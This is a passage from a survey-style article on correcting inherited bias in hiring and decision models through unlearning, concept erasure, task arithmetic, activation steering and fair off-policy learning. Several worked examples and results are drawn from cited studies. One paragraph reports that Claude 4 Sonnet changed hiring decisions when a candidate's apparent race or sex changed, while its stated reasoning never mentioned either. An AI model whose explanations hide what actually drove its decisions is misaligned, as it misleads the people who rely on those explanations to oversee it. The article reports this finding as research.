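Aylapuram, Elluru and Agarwal (2025), in *Bias-Aware Machine Unlearning*, made that comparison on three sets of images. In photographs of 200 bird species, the bias was a link between species and how far away the bird appeared. In CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures of animals and vehicles, they created a bias by putting a red patch on half of the birds. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, the model had to detect smiles, and women smile more often than men in the pictures. For each set, they chose images to forget, retrained the model without them, and tried several approximate unlearning methods.

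| Images | Cut in parity gap from retraining | Largest cut from an approximate method | Test accuracy of that method (original model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species | 94.5% | 94.9% | 65.1% (78.7%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 83.3% | 30.3% | 79.0% (85.5%) |
| CelebA | Gap grew by 29.6% | 97.4% | 50.9% (94.2%) |

The retraining column is a direct test of premise 2. Deletion worked on CIFAR-10, where the researchers had added the patch themselves and knew exactly which pictures had it. On CelebA, even perfect unlearning would have widened the parity gap. Of the three datasets, CelebA is the most like a hiring record, because the link with gender appears throughout the collection and nobody added it deliberately.

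The 97.4% improvement on CelebA reported in the paper's abstract came from gradient ascent, which left the model right only 50.9% of the time on a yes-or-no question. Random guessing would be about as accurate and would also treat men and women equally. Two other methods kept most of the accuracy, but one widened the parity gap and the other widened the gap in equalized odds.

Aylapuram and colleagues left Fast Model Debias out of the CelebA test because they had no simple way to construct counterfactuals, which would have to show the same face as a person of the other sex. Chen and colleagues had used CelebA for different tasks, including predicting hair colour, by pairing photographs of different people who were alike on other recorded traits, though they admit that these pairs are not strict counterfactuals. An employer working with CVs would also have to choose between constructing counterfactuals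 and pairing similar people.

Fast Model Debias gave the largest improvement on bird species, but on CIFAR-10 it widened the parity gap by 35%. The flipped copies were birds with the patch covered, and Aylapuram and colleagues think the model began to predict from the absence of a patch. They recommend balancing the pairs in both directions to prevent this.

### Records that are hard to forget

Approximate unlearning may have particular trouble with biased records. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Easy to Learn, Yet Hard to Forget*, trained image models on datasets in which 99.5% of the pictures fitted a misleading pattern, such as waterbirds over water. They then tried to make each model forget one whole class of pictures. The pictures that fitted the pattern were the hardest to forget. On the Waterbirds dataset, a model still recognised 35% of the training pictures in the class it was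 meant to forget after gradient ascent, while a retrained model recognised none.

The models partly unlearned their reliance on the background instead of the class they were meant to forget, and became better at recognising the few pictures in that class that broke the pattern. Kwon and colleagues call this shortcut unlearning. They trace it to the shape of the loss, which is flatter around pictures that fit the pattern, so a small change in the model's settings hardly changes the loss on those pictures.

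The loss of the shortcut, which might help remove bias, probably wouldn't carry over to hiring. The Waterbirds models could use the bird itself instead, which the labels described correctly, and Kwon and colleagues were forgetting an entire class, which for an employer would mean forgetting every rejection. The difficulty of forgetting is more likely to carry over. Rejections of B fit what the policy has already learned about B, so a method that changes the model in small steps may take a long time to forget them.

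Even full retraining leaves a pattern in place if enough similar records remain. In *Forgetting Similar Samples*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added altered versions of certain images to a training set, deleted the originals and retrained the model from scratch. They then reconstructed training images from the retrained model. The reconstructions still closely resembled the deleted images, but they no longer did when the altered versions were left out of the training set. The result was similar for language models when the training data included rewordings of a deleted question and answer.

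Xu and colleagues consider this a failure of unlearning because they define unlearning as removing all of a record's influence. It is not a failure under the retraining standard, but an employer that wants to remove the biased pattern still has reason to worry. If the employer could find only 50 of the 150 qualified people whom the recruiters wrongly rejected, the retrained policy would hire 250 out of 450, or 56%.

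For images, they propose deleting the most similar records too. In the worked example, this would not reduce the bias. The records most similar to that of a qualified person from B who was rejected belong to other qualified people from B. The recruiters hired half of them, so the deletions would remove hires and rejections in equal numbers and leave their hiring rate at 50%.

### When deletion is enough

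Deletion works well when only a few records are wrong. Suppose the recruiters had treated B fairly and hired 400 of its 500 qualified applicants, but a clerk entered ten of the hires as rejections. The policy would learn a hiring rate of 78%. Deleting the ten records would raise it to 390/490, or 79.6%, which is close enough to the true 80% that few employers would correct the labels instead. TrajDeleter's success with corrupted robot data was similar, since no more than 5% of the trajectories were bad.

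Isolated errors are also the easiest to find. Zhu and Cangelosi ranked the pictures in MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, by self-influence, which measures how much a record reduces the model's error on that same record. A mislabelled digit tends to score highly because the other pictures don't help the model predict its label. Sixteen of the top 20 were mislabelled or ambiguous.

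The same search would mislead an employer whose recruiters shared a prejudice, because when most decisions about a group are prejudiced, the fairer ones look like mistakes. In the worked example, self-influence is proportional to the squared difference between the recorded decision and the learned hiring rate. That squared difference is 0.25 for a qualified person from B who was rejected and 0.81 for an unqualified person from B who was hired. The search would therefore flag the 50 unqualified people hired from B first, and deleting their records would widen the gap.

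Deletion can even restore the fair rate exactly if the employer chooses records by who made the decision, regardless of what the decision was. Suppose that ten recruiters each assess 50 of B's qualified applicants, assigned at random. Nine of them hire 80%, and the tenth hires nobody, so the recorded rate is 360/500, or 72%. If the employer deletes all 50 of the tenth recruiter's decisions, the rate becomes 360/450, or 80%. The employer doesn't have to work out which of the 50 rejections were unfair. Deleting only the 40 unfair ones would give 360/460, or 78.3%.

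An employer that expected this problem could use SISA with a separate shard for each recruiter, then remove one recruiter's influence by dropping one of the ten models. It would need a record of who made each decision, and most of the other recruiters would have to be fair. The random assignment also matters, because if the tenth recruiter had handled every application for engineering jobs, deleting those decisions would leave the policy with no engineering applications to learn from.

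## Erasing group information inside a model

An employer that cannot tell which records reflect discrimination can keep them all and try to remove what the policy has learned about who belongs to which group. The theory is that a policy that cannot distinguish A from B cannot treat them differently.

Attribute unlearning, also called feature unlearning, is meant to remove group information from inside a trained model. *Efficient Attribute Unlearning* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2022) aims for a model that behaves like one trained on the same data without the attribute. Retraining can't produce such a model, because nobody can remove a person's age from a photograph or every trace of sex from a CV. Deleting every record that contains the attribute would leave nothing to train on, because every applicant belongs to some group. *Don't Forget Too Much* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) makes this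 point about age, gender and skin colour, and suggests feature unlearning as a remedy for bias.

Guo and colleagues split a neural network into a lower part, which turns an image into intermediate numbers, and an upper part, which makes the decision. A small extra network estimates how much information these numbers contain about the attribute to be erased. Training adjusts the lower part to reduce that information while keeping the rest. This happens during training, so it does not help an employer whose policy is already finished.

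In *Don't Forget Too Much*, Xu and colleagues start from a trained model. One network masks part of each input while another, the adversary, tries to guess the attribute from what is left. The developer then trains the original model further on the masked inputs. Both methods require labels for each person's attribute, although Xu and colleagues also offer a version that looks for patterns without them. Both teams worked with images, and Xu and colleagues assume that the unwanted feature is not vital to the task. That is reasonable for skin colour in a street photograph, but much less so for group membership when unfair colleges have affected who is qualified.

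### Linear concept erasure

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) introduces least-squares concept erasure, a method that edits a model's intermediate numbers with an exact guarantee that no linear classifier can use them to predict the group. A linear classifier multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Among all edits of the same simple form that give this guarantee, LEACE changes the numbers least.

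Let x be one person's list of numbers and μ the average list. The formula is

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

W rescales the numbers so that they have equal spread and are uncorrelated with one another, P picks out the part that is correlated with the group, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. With only two groups this simplifies to

r(x) = x − s(x)d, where s(x) = dᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / dᵀΣ⁻¹d

Here d is group A's average minus group B's, and Σ describes how the numbers vary together. The score s(x) measures how typical of group A a person's numbers are, and it averages exactly 1 higher in A than in B. Subtracting s(x) times d therefore makes the groups' averages equal.

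Belrose and colleagues prove that some linear classifier can do better than giving everyone the same guess if and only if the group averages differ.

In the variant of the worked example where 500 people in A are qualified but only 300 in B, reformed recruiters hire 80% of the qualified and 20% of the rest in both groups. Each applicant has two numbers, one for being qualified (1 or 0) and one for belonging to A (1 or 0). LEACE sets the second number to 0.5 for everyone. It also subtracts 0.1 from the first number for everyone in A and adds 0.1 for everyone in B, because the groups' averages differ by 0.2. The last column shows the hiring rates if the employer then fits a linear policy to the recruiters' decisions.

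| Applicant | Qualification before | Qualification after | Chance of being hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified, A | 1 | 0.9 | 74% |
| Unqualified, A | 0 | −0.1 | 14% |
| Qualified, B | 1 | 1.1 | 86% |
| Unqualified, B | 0 | 0.1 | 26% |

The policy now hires 44% of each group, so it satisfies demographic parity. But the third column still reveals every applicant's group, because 0.9 and −0.1 mean A, and 1.1 and 0.1 mean B. A linear classifier cannot use this pattern, because it can only treat a higher number as more or less typical of A, but a small neural network could learn it easily.

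### Information that survives erasure

Word embeddings are lists of numbers that represent words, and words used in similar contexts get similar lists. Before 2019, one method had found a "gender direction", the difference between the lists for "he" and "she", and set every neutral word's position along it to zero. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) agreed that this removed the direction but argued that it mostly hid the bias, which became the main objection to erasure.

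"Lipstick on a Pig" (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) tested whether word vectors, the lists of numbers that represent words in a model, still carried gender information after an edit meant to remove it. A program sorted the edited vectors of the 1,000 words that had leaned most strongly towards either gender into two clusters, without any information about gender. The clusters matched the words' original leanings 92.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% before the edit. A nonlinear classifier trained on 1,000 gendered words guessed the original leanings of 4,000 others correctly 88.9% of the time, down from 98.3%. Another method, which tried to confine gender to one number during training and then dropped that number, hid gender better from the clustering (85.6%) but worse from the classifier (96.5%).

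The edit failed because most words kept their positions relative to each other. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver". Gonen and Goldberg warn that a CV classifier could learn from such cues to favour men while being "oblivious" to gender, a worry that Amazon's hiring tool also raised.

The percentages would probably be lower for ordinary vocabulary, since Gonen and Goldberg tested the most gendered words. LEACE also improves on the methods they criticized, because it finds the relevant direction in the data instead of relying on a pair of pronouns. But it doesn't prevent nonlinear classifiers from recovering the erased information. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) applied LEACE to four image models and 85 pairs of attributes in the CelebA photographs of celebrities. They measured how well the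 erased attribute could be recovered using AUROC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random person with the attribute above a random person without it (0.5 for guessing).

On the data used to fit LEACE, a linear classifier scored exactly 0.5, as the theorem guarantees. On new photographs it scored about 0.54 to 0.55, and a small neural network scored 0.86 to 0.90. An employer that checked only with a linear classifier would conclude that the attribute was gone. The results are consistent with an earlier conjecture by Belrose and colleagues that no practical edit can stop every nonlinear method from recovering the attribute without also destroying useful information, unless someone knows in detail how the data were generated.

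These results do not show that a hiring policy would use the surviving information, because the neural network in the test was trained to predict the attribute and a hiring policy is not. But a policy trained on biased decisions may learn to use group information, because it helps predict those decisions. LEACE limits what the policy can do with that information if its final step is linear. The guarantee does not cover decisions made when several nonlinear layers follow the edit, so the employer then has to check the policy's decisions directly.

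### Which differences to erase

The table above shows another drawback. A qualified person from B now has an 86% chance of being hired and a qualified person from A only 74%, although the recruiters treated them equally. He and colleagues prove that something like this must happen whenever group membership is associated with the correct answer. B has fewer qualified people, so equalizing the groups' averages without discarding qualification altogether requires giving different numbers to people with the same qualification.

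Their alternative, TC-LEACE, removes group differences separately among people who share the same answer. In the example, it leaves qualification at 1 and 0, so the policy treats equally qualified people alike, as the reformed recruiters did. It hires 50% of A and 38% of B. An employer choosing between the two erasers is therefore choosing between demographic parity and equal opportunity.

He and colleagues tested both methods on chest X-rays from a New Zealand hospital. The task was to detect a collapsed lung while hiding whether the patient had a chest tube, which doctors often use to treat the condition. LEACE cut a linear classifier's AUROC for collapsed lungs from 0.907 to 0.731, while TC-LEACE cut it only to 0.865. After either edit, an attacker who knew the diagnosis could still detect the tube, with a score of about 0.77.

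TC-LEACE is attractive when a hospital has reliable diagnoses, as this one did. An employer usually has only its recruiters' decisions. If the employer in the original worked example used those decisions as the correct answers, TC-LEACE would treat the link between group and being hired as legitimate and preserve it, even though the employer wanted to remove it.

### No guilty records, but perhaps an unfair standard

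The best argument for erasure is that the employer does not have to work out which rejections were due to prejudice. It only needs to know the group of enough people to estimate the difference between the group averages. Erasure therefore does not depend on Premise 1, and neither does the version of Fast Model Debias that uses only outside cases.

In place of premise 2, the employer must now assume that a policy without group information would be free of the bias. This assumption failed for the blind policy, which spread the recruiters' harshness over both groups. It can also fail when a standard is unfair to some people within each group. Suppose the recruiters came to distrust evening degrees because they associated them with B, and cut every evening graduate's chance of being hired by 30 percentage points. Evening graduates do the job as well as others, and they make up 60% of B and 20%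 of A.

With group among the inputs, a linear policy fitted after LEACE would raise everyone's chance of getting the job by 6 points in B and lower it by 6 in A, which closes the gap between the groups. But within each group, an evening graduate would still be 30 points less likely to get the job than an equally good applicant with a daytime degree. This penalty would affect 600 people in B and 200 in A. No test for group information would reveal it, because the policy no longer needs to distinguish A from B to apply it, so someone would have to ask whether evening degrees matter.

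### Subtracting a task vector

A different kind of edit changes the model's settings instead of its intermediate numbers. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, define a task vector as the change in a model's settings when someone trains it further on a task. Adding the vector to the original model makes it better at the task, and subtracting it makes the model worse. To use this against bias, a developer deliberately trains a copy of the model on biased data and then moves the original the opposite way:

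θ_new = θ₀ − λ(θ_biased − θ₀)

where θ₀ holds the original settings and λ controls the size of the correction. *Mitigating Social Biases in Language Models through Unlearning* (2024) applied the idea to stereotypes in language models, after earlier work had used it mainly against toxic text.

Pote and Pradhan (2025), in *Unlearning Machine Learning Bias using Task Vector Arithmetic*, tested task vector subtraction on TabNet, a neural network for tabular data. They used Adult, a census extract on incomes, and COMPAS, a set of 7,214 records about criminal reoffending. They report that subtraction substantially narrowed group gaps on both datasets and reduced accuracy by 2–3%. Training directly on less biased data, and then pushing the model further in that direction, reduced accuracy much more.

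It is hard to know how much to subtract. Suppose a policy's only settings are its hiring rates, which start at 80% for qualified people from group A and 50% for qualified people from group B. Training on an especially biased subset moves them to 90% and 35%. Subtracting the whole change (λ = 1) from the original rates gives 70% and 65%. The rates meet at 68% when λ is 1.2, and beyond that the policy favours B. An employer that measures the gap can stop at 1.2, but the policy would then hire 68% of qualified people from each group, when fair recruiters would have hired 80%.

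Subtraction also relies on part of premise 1, because someone has to choose the especially biased data. They don't have to find all of it, since the extra training only has to move the model's settings in roughly the right direction. But the chosen data may differ from the rest of the data in other ways, and subtraction reverses everything the model learned from it.

Combining several such edits is even riskier. In *On Fairness of Task Arithmetic*, Gomezjurado Gonzalez, Naganuma and colleagues (2025) trained separate copies of a language model to detect hate speech in posts about different groups, then added the resulting changes together. Compared with ordinary training, accuracy and fairness improved for some groups and declined for others, with no consistent pattern. They caution that components that are fair separately may not be fair when combined.

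### Bias with no separable source

Employers increasingly screen applicants with large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text before anyone uses them for hiring. Premise 1 looks hopeless for these models. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 780 saved versions of models from different stages of training. In a model with about a billion parameters, the preference for stereotyped sentences rose most sharply during the first 7% of initial training, around when the model was acquiring basic language skills. Models also preferred a stereotype more strongly when its words appeared together more often in the training text. The bias seems to come from the same word patterns that models learn to write from.

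Yahia and colleagues also compared 25 models trained on different mixtures of text. Leaving out Reddit made the gender scores more even on both tests, but it moved the race scores in opposite directions. Leaving out any source increased stereotyping about physical appearance on one test and about religion on the other. Some of these changes may be due to chance, since the scores for physical appearance varied by 19 percentage points between models that differed only in the random numbers used in training. If removing all of Reddit has no clear effect, searching for individual documents that cause bias is unlikely to work better.

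### Unlearning stereotyped wording

Most research on unlearning social bias in language models measures bias in wording. Two standard tests, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, use pairs of similar sentences, one that fits a stereotype and one that contradicts it. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model assigns the stereotyped sentence a higher probability, and the ideal score is 50%.

In *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained models to make stereotyped sentences less likely and the opposite ones more likely, while keeping the models' output on unrelated text close to the original. If the score for some type of bias fell below 50, they swapped the two sets of sentences. They trained on one part of StereoSet and tested on another.

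| Model | StereoSet score before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 62.7 | 50.8 |
| GPT-2 Large | 64.3 | 50.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 65.2 | 49.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 67.7 | 51.7 |

The models' ability to tell meaningful sentences from irrelevant ones fell by less than 1.5 points. The correction also reduced bias on two other tests. Llama 3's religion score on CrowS-Pairs dropped from 74 to 52, and bias fell on BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about people.

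The method does well on the tests, but it resembles training towards a target more than forgetting, because it requires examples of the preferred answer, just as the robot needed correct demonstrations. An average of 50 also doesn't show that a model is unbiased, since a model with strong stereotypes in half the pairs and equally strong reverse stereotypes in the other half would score the same. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) reports that reducing one kind of bias can make others worse.

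Edits to intermediate numbers have had some success on similar tests. *Shifting Perspectives* (2025) added a fixed "steering vector" to Mistral 7B's intermediate numbers as it answered BBQ questions. Accuracy on questions about age rose from 40.5% to 67.3%, compared with 55.8% when the researchers corrected the model with instructions. Steering is closely related to concept erasure. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that steering a model to erase a direction is the same as LEACE when the numbers are uncorrelated and have equal spread.

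A recruiter doesn't ask a model which of two sentences is more likely, so none of these scores shows whom it would interview.

### Unlearning bias in hiring decisions

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave language models real CVs and asked whether to offer the candidate an interview. They changed only the names, to suggest a Black or white, male or female candidate. Every prompt included an instruction against bias, and they averaged their results over four versions of that instruction.

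The instructions worked with simple prompts, where the gaps in interview rates were close to zero. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared. Mistral Small 24B's gap rose from 2 points to 11. Three leading commercial models of the time, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when the prompt described Meta.

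The gaps always favoured Black over white candidates and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language in Meta's description of itself caused the gaps, but removing it barely changed their size. A wording test would not have predicted the direction of the gaps, since such tests usually find that models prefer stereotypes that disparage Black people and women.

Asking the commercial models to explain their reasoning removed the racial gap in the Meta setting, but the gap returned when the prompt also limited selection to the top 10% of candidates. The explanations did not help detect the bias. In one setting, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 CVs when the candidate's apparent race or sex changed, but its stated reasoning never mentioned either.

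Karvonen and Marks then edited four models whose internal numbers they could access. To find a direction for race, they averaged each model's intermediate numbers over prompts about Black people and over prompts about white people, and took the difference. They did the same for gender. If u is such a direction, scaled to length 1, and b is the midpoint between the two groups along it, the edit is

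v′ = v − (u·v − b)u

where v is the list of numbers at one point in the model. This moves everything to the midpoint between the groups and leaves other directions alone. They applied it to every layer and every piece of text while the model was running.

The edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every setting and usually below 1. The directions came from artificial prompts, so they had to carry over to real CVs. They also worked when a college affiliation was the only clue to race. Without the edit, models favoured applicants from Howard University or Morehouse College, two historically Black institutions, over those from Georgetown or Emory. Derek Mobley, who also lists Morehouse, alleges the opposite effect.

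On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the edit lowered the score of Mistral Small by 0.1 points and that of the smaller of two Gemma-3 models by 3.7 points. In settings without bias, it changed the overall acceptance rate by at most 1.8 points. Setting the directions to zero, instead of to the midpoint, damaged the Gemma-3 models so badly that they could not give valid answers.

This is the best evidence in favour of erasure, because it concerns decisions and shows that erasure works where instructions fail. But it tests only for discrimination by signal, so a small gap does not show that the model applies a sensible standard to either group. Most of the prompts lacked detailed job descriptions, and the researchers studied only two racial groups and two genders. An employer that rents a commercial model usually cannot make such an edit, because it has no access to the model's internal numbers.

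Other work suggests that the edit may not always carry over as well to other settings. Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, found representations of race in two smaller models as they decided on college admissions. In Gemma, the same edit cut a bias score for hiring by 63%, from 7.28 to 2.67. In Llama 3.2, edits found in one setting did little in others. Nguyen and Tan conclude that a model's representation of race is specific to the kind of decision. Karvonen and Marks used different models and edited every layer, which may explain their greater success, but an employer would be wise to test an edit on the prompts it actually uses.

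The test would also have to be repeated whenever the model changes. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) used CVs that were identical except for the name and found that racial bias reversed direction between generations of models. The result also depended on the prompt. A fixed correction that offsets one model's favouritism could therefore worsen the next model's. Moving both groups to a midpoint is safer, because it does not assume which group the model favours.

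### When training continues

Employers often train a model further after they obtain it, for example on their own files, and this can bring the bias back. Belrose and colleagues saw this on a small scale when they used LEACE to erase gender from a language model's internal representations of short biographies, from which a linear classifier predicted each person's profession. The typical gap between women and men in how often the classifier was correct fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the classifier to the edited representations raised the gap to 0.158, reversing about two-thirds of the improvement, and increased accuracy by less than a point. LEACE had equalized the average representations of men and women overall, but not among nurses or among surgeons, and the refitted classifier probably used the remaining differences.

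Gandhi, Singh and Hegde (2026) report in *RobustDebias* that even ordinary further training often amplifies social bias in BERT, a family of language models common in text classification. They change the training procedure to prevent this.

Liu and colleagues are more optimistic. They took the change in settings that had corrected Llama 3 and added it to a version already trained further to follow instructions, whose StereoSet score then fell from 66.0 to 50.8. They infer that once a base model is unbiased, models built from it will be essentially unbiased too. The experiment does not test this, because they applied the correction after the further training. Yahia and colleagues found that later training largely preserves a model's stereotypes, which is some reason to hope that it would also preserve a correction, but they studied uncorrected models.

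Neither Liu and colleagues nor Karvonen and Marks trained a corrected model on biased decisions and then measured it again. If an employer trained such a model on its recruiters' past decisions, the training would reward the model for recovering group information, because in those records group membership still helps predict who was hired.

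## Training a fair policy on unfair records

An employer can also keep every record and change what the program learns from them. It might add a fairness requirement to the training, rewrite the inputs or adjust the finished policy's decisions. None of these methods requires a forget set, so premises 1 and 3 no longer matter. Each instead requires an assumption about how past decision-makers distorted the record.

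### Estimating what each group would gain

To compare policies, the employer has to estimate how each would have worked out for people about whom it would have decided differently than the recruiters did. Inverse propensity weighting, a method from offline policy learning, does this by multiplying each recorded reward by π/μ, where π is the new policy's probability of making the recorded decision and μ, called the propensity, is the recruiters' probability of making it. The employer can also average the weighted rewards within each group g to estimate the policy's value for that group, V_g.

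Suppose that 200 of the 250 qualified people hired from B did well, and that the reward is 1 for each of them and 0 for everyone else. For a policy that hires every qualified applicant from B:

- each success counts 1/0.5 = 2 times
- the estimate is 200 × 2 = 400 successes among the 500 qualified applicants

The estimate depends heavily on μ. If the employer wrongly put the recruiters' hiring rate at 40%, each success would count 2.5 times and the estimate would rise to 500. A doubly robust estimator reduces this risk by starting from a prediction of each person's reward and using the weights only to correct the prediction errors. If a model predicts 0.7 for everyone, the starting estimate is 350. The errors among the 250 hires add up to 200 × 0.3 − 50 × 0.7 = 25. The correct weight of 2 gives an estimate of 350 + 50 = 400, and the wrong weight gives 412.5 instead of 500. If the model had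 predicted 0.8, the errors would have cancelled and any weight would have given 400.

The method requires that every kind of person had some chance of each decision, a condition called positivity. A very small chance is nearly as bad as none. If the recruiters had hired only five of B's 500 qualified applicants, each hire would stand for 100 applicants, and one unfair rating from a manager would change the estimate by 100 people. The method also requires a record of whatever past decision-makers acted on, which is easiest to get when software made the decisions from recorded inputs.

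### Fair decisions and fair benefits

Frauen, Melnychuk and Feuerriegel (2023), in *Fair Off-Policy Learning from Observational Data*, use these estimates to train neural-network policies under two kinds of fairness requirement, one on the decisions and the other on how much each group benefits from them.

They introduce the first, action fairness, as giving the same decision to people who differ only in a protected attribute. Their formal definition is stricter and requires decisions to be statistically independent of the group, which amounts to demographic parity. A policy that treats equally qualified people alike would violate this definition in the variant of the worked example where unfair colleges left only 300 qualified applicants in group B.

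The second, value fairness, compares V_A with V_B. An envy-free policy keeps the difference below a chosen limit, and a max-min policy makes the worse-off group's value as high as possible. Frauen and colleagues prove that the max-min requirement adds nothing if the policy can use group membership freely, because some policy with the highest overall value already meets it. Such a policy makes the best decision for every person, and helping one group takes nothing from the other. If an employer had only 800 jobs to fill, however, hiring more people from one group would leave fewer jobs for the other.

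Training has two stages. In the first, one network rewrites each person's inputs as a new set of numbers, a second tries to predict the outcome from those numbers and a third tries to guess the group. The first network learns to help the second and to leave the third with even odds. Attribute unlearning relies on a similar contest between networks. In the second stage, another network learns to turn the rewritten inputs into decisions. For envy-free fairness with two groups, it maximizes

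V(π) − λ |V_A(π) − V_B(π)|

where λ sets the weight on equal benefit.

Frauen and colleagues first tested the method on 3,000 simulated cases modelled on lending, where they knew the outcome each decision would have produced. The fair policies below use the doubly robust estimator, and the last two combine action fairness with a form of value fairness.

| Policy | Value for everyone | Group 0 | Group 1 |
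|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible, no fairness requirement | 1.24 | 0.74 | 1.46 |
| Action fairness | 1.01 | 0.02 | 1.43 |
| Action fairness, envy-free | 0.86 | 0.34 | 1.09 |
| Action fairness, max-min | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

Requiring equal decisions removed nearly all of group 0's benefit but barely reduced group 1's. Even the best action-fair policy computed with full knowledge of the simulation gave group 0 a benefit of only 0.01, so the training did not cause the loss. The averages imply that group 0 made up about 30% of the cases, so a policy that cannot distinguish between the groups presumably chooses the actions that suit the majority.

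The max-min requirement repaired this damage, but it was no better than having no fairness requirement. Group 0 did as well as it would have without the requirement, and group 1 lost half its benefit. Frauen and colleagues write that the max-min policy achieved a higher worst-case value than the unrestricted one, but their figures show 0.73 for the max-min policy and 0.74 for the unrestricted one, and their proof implies that the max-min policy could not have done better.

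Their real data come from Oregon, which offered free health insurance to around 30,000 low-income adults in 2008. They trained policies to assign insurance in a way that reduced medical costs without favouring either sex. Action fairness cut the correlation between sex and the policy's decisions from 0.129 to 0.015, and lowered the estimated value only from 0.137 to 0.130. This is encouraging, but the values are estimates from the same record, because nobody knows what would have happened to people under the new policies. Oregon had also chosen people by lottery, so the record contained no prejudiced decisions for the method to overcome.

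### Keeping a gap from growing

A policy can create a gap between groups even when past decision-makers treated everyone alike. *Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits* (Guo, Luo and colleagues, 2025) turned a dataset of 2,392 students into a decision problem by rewarding a program for choosing each student's correct grade band. The students were split into two groups by their parents' education. The simulated past decision-maker chose at random and was right for 24% of one group and 22% of the other. A policy trained on this record was right for 69% and 56%, and the gap grew from 2 points to 14.

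Their method maximizes the overall reward while keeping the gap between the groups below a limit. During training, a penalty rises whenever the gap exceeds the limit, which gives more weight to the group that is doing worse. With a limit of 7 points, the average gap on the student data was 5 points and the overall reward was practically unchanged. If the penalty becomes too large, the better-off group's weight turns negative, and training then favors decisions that lower that group's reward. Guo and colleagues point out that capping the penalty can prevent this.

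They also used 320,120 real records of reminders to collect a prescription, where the decision is when to send the message. In the record, the success rate was 73% for women and 69% for men. Choosing the best times without a constraint raised the estimated rates to 80% and 73%, which widened the gap to 7 points. With the constraint, the rates were 79% and 75%, so both groups still improved on the record and the gap stayed at 4 points. An employer with a 20-point gap in its own record would need a much tighter constraint, and its measured gap would be only as reliable as the recorded rewards.

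### Removing a group's effect from a series of decisions

When a policy makes a series of decisions about the same person, group membership can affect the information used for each decision both directly and through earlier information and treatment. In *Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Data Preprocessing*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) aim to make every decision in such a series counterfactually fair.

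Wang and colleagues' main case is PowerED, a 12-week programme to reduce opioid misuse. Each week, software assigned each patient an automated call of under five minutes, a longer recorded call or a 20-minute live call with a counsellor. They cite research finding that Hispanic Americans often report fewer pain conditions despite being more sensitive to pain. Software that relies on reported pain could therefore give Hispanic patients less time with counsellors, even without data on their ethnicity.

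Their remedy is to replace each report with a list of what the patient would have reported as a member of each group. For the first week, the method subtracts the average for the patient's own group and adds the other group's average. After that it uses

ŝₜ(g′) = sₜ − m(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, g) + m(ŝₜ₋₁(g′), aₜ₋₁, g′)

where sₜ is this week's report, aₜ₋₁ is last week's treatment, g is the patient's group, ŝₜ(g′) is the estimated report in group g′, and m is a model's prediction of the next report.

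Suppose the average first report is 6 in group A and 5 in group B. A patient from B who reports 4 would have reported 5 in A, so the policy receives the pair (5, 4). A patient from A who reports 5 produces the same pair and gets the same treatment. For the second week, the model predicts 4.2 for the patient from B and 4.8 for her counterpart in A. She reports 3.2, one point below the prediction, so the method also subtracts one point from her counterpart's prediction and records the pair (3.8, 3.2).

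The method adjusts the rewards in a similar way and averages them across the groups. Any standard offline learning program can then train on the new record. Wang and colleagues prove that if patients' responses follow the same pattern throughout, the best policy of this kind needs only the current pair, not the whole history.

Carrying the one point over from B to A assumes additive noise, meaning that whatever makes a patient unusual shifts her report by the same amount in every group. If reports in A varied twice as widely as in B, one point below expectation in B might correspond to two points in A, and the method would get her counterpart wrong. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption can be restrictive. The method also needs to know each patient's group when it makes a decision, because it subtracts that group's average.

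How a fairness definition handles past treatment matters more for inherited bias. The definition used here holds earlier treatments fixed, so if older software gave patients from B fewer counsellor calls and their condition worsened, the new policy does not have to make up for it. Wang and colleagues describe a stricter definition that would correct for past treatment, but it reduces the total benefit a policy can achieve.

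In the simulations, unfairness was the share of decisions that would change if a person's group changed. The method became fairer as the number of simulated people rose from 100 to 2,000. A policy that also used the protected attribute earned the highest reward but was much less fair. The same measure was then applied to the 207 PowerED patients.

| Decisions that change with the group | Education | Age | Sex | Ethnicity |
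|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy uses the protected attribute | 44% | 59% | 61% | 39% |
| Policy leaves it out | 10% | 10% | 8% | 21% |
| Wang and colleagues' method | 6% | 8% | 7% | 16% |

According to the paper's abstract, the method "greatly enhances fair access to counseling". That is true compared with the first row, but most of the improvement came from leaving the attribute out. The method itself added between 1 and 5 points, with the largest gain for ethnicity. The data also provide little evidence about how much fairness lowers a policy's value, because every policy, including one that assigned treatments at random, had an estimated value between 56.5 and 57.3.

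Nobody can observe a patient as a member of another group, so Wang and colleagues trained a model on the PowerED data to simulate those decisions. If the model is wrong about how ethnicity affects reported pain, the percentages are wrong too. PowerED is otherwise a favourable case because software made its past decisions using only recorded information, so no unrecorded reasons could distort the estimates. Zhang, Wang and colleagues published *PyCFRL*, a Python library for this kind of preprocessing, in August 2026.

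### Adjusting a finished policy

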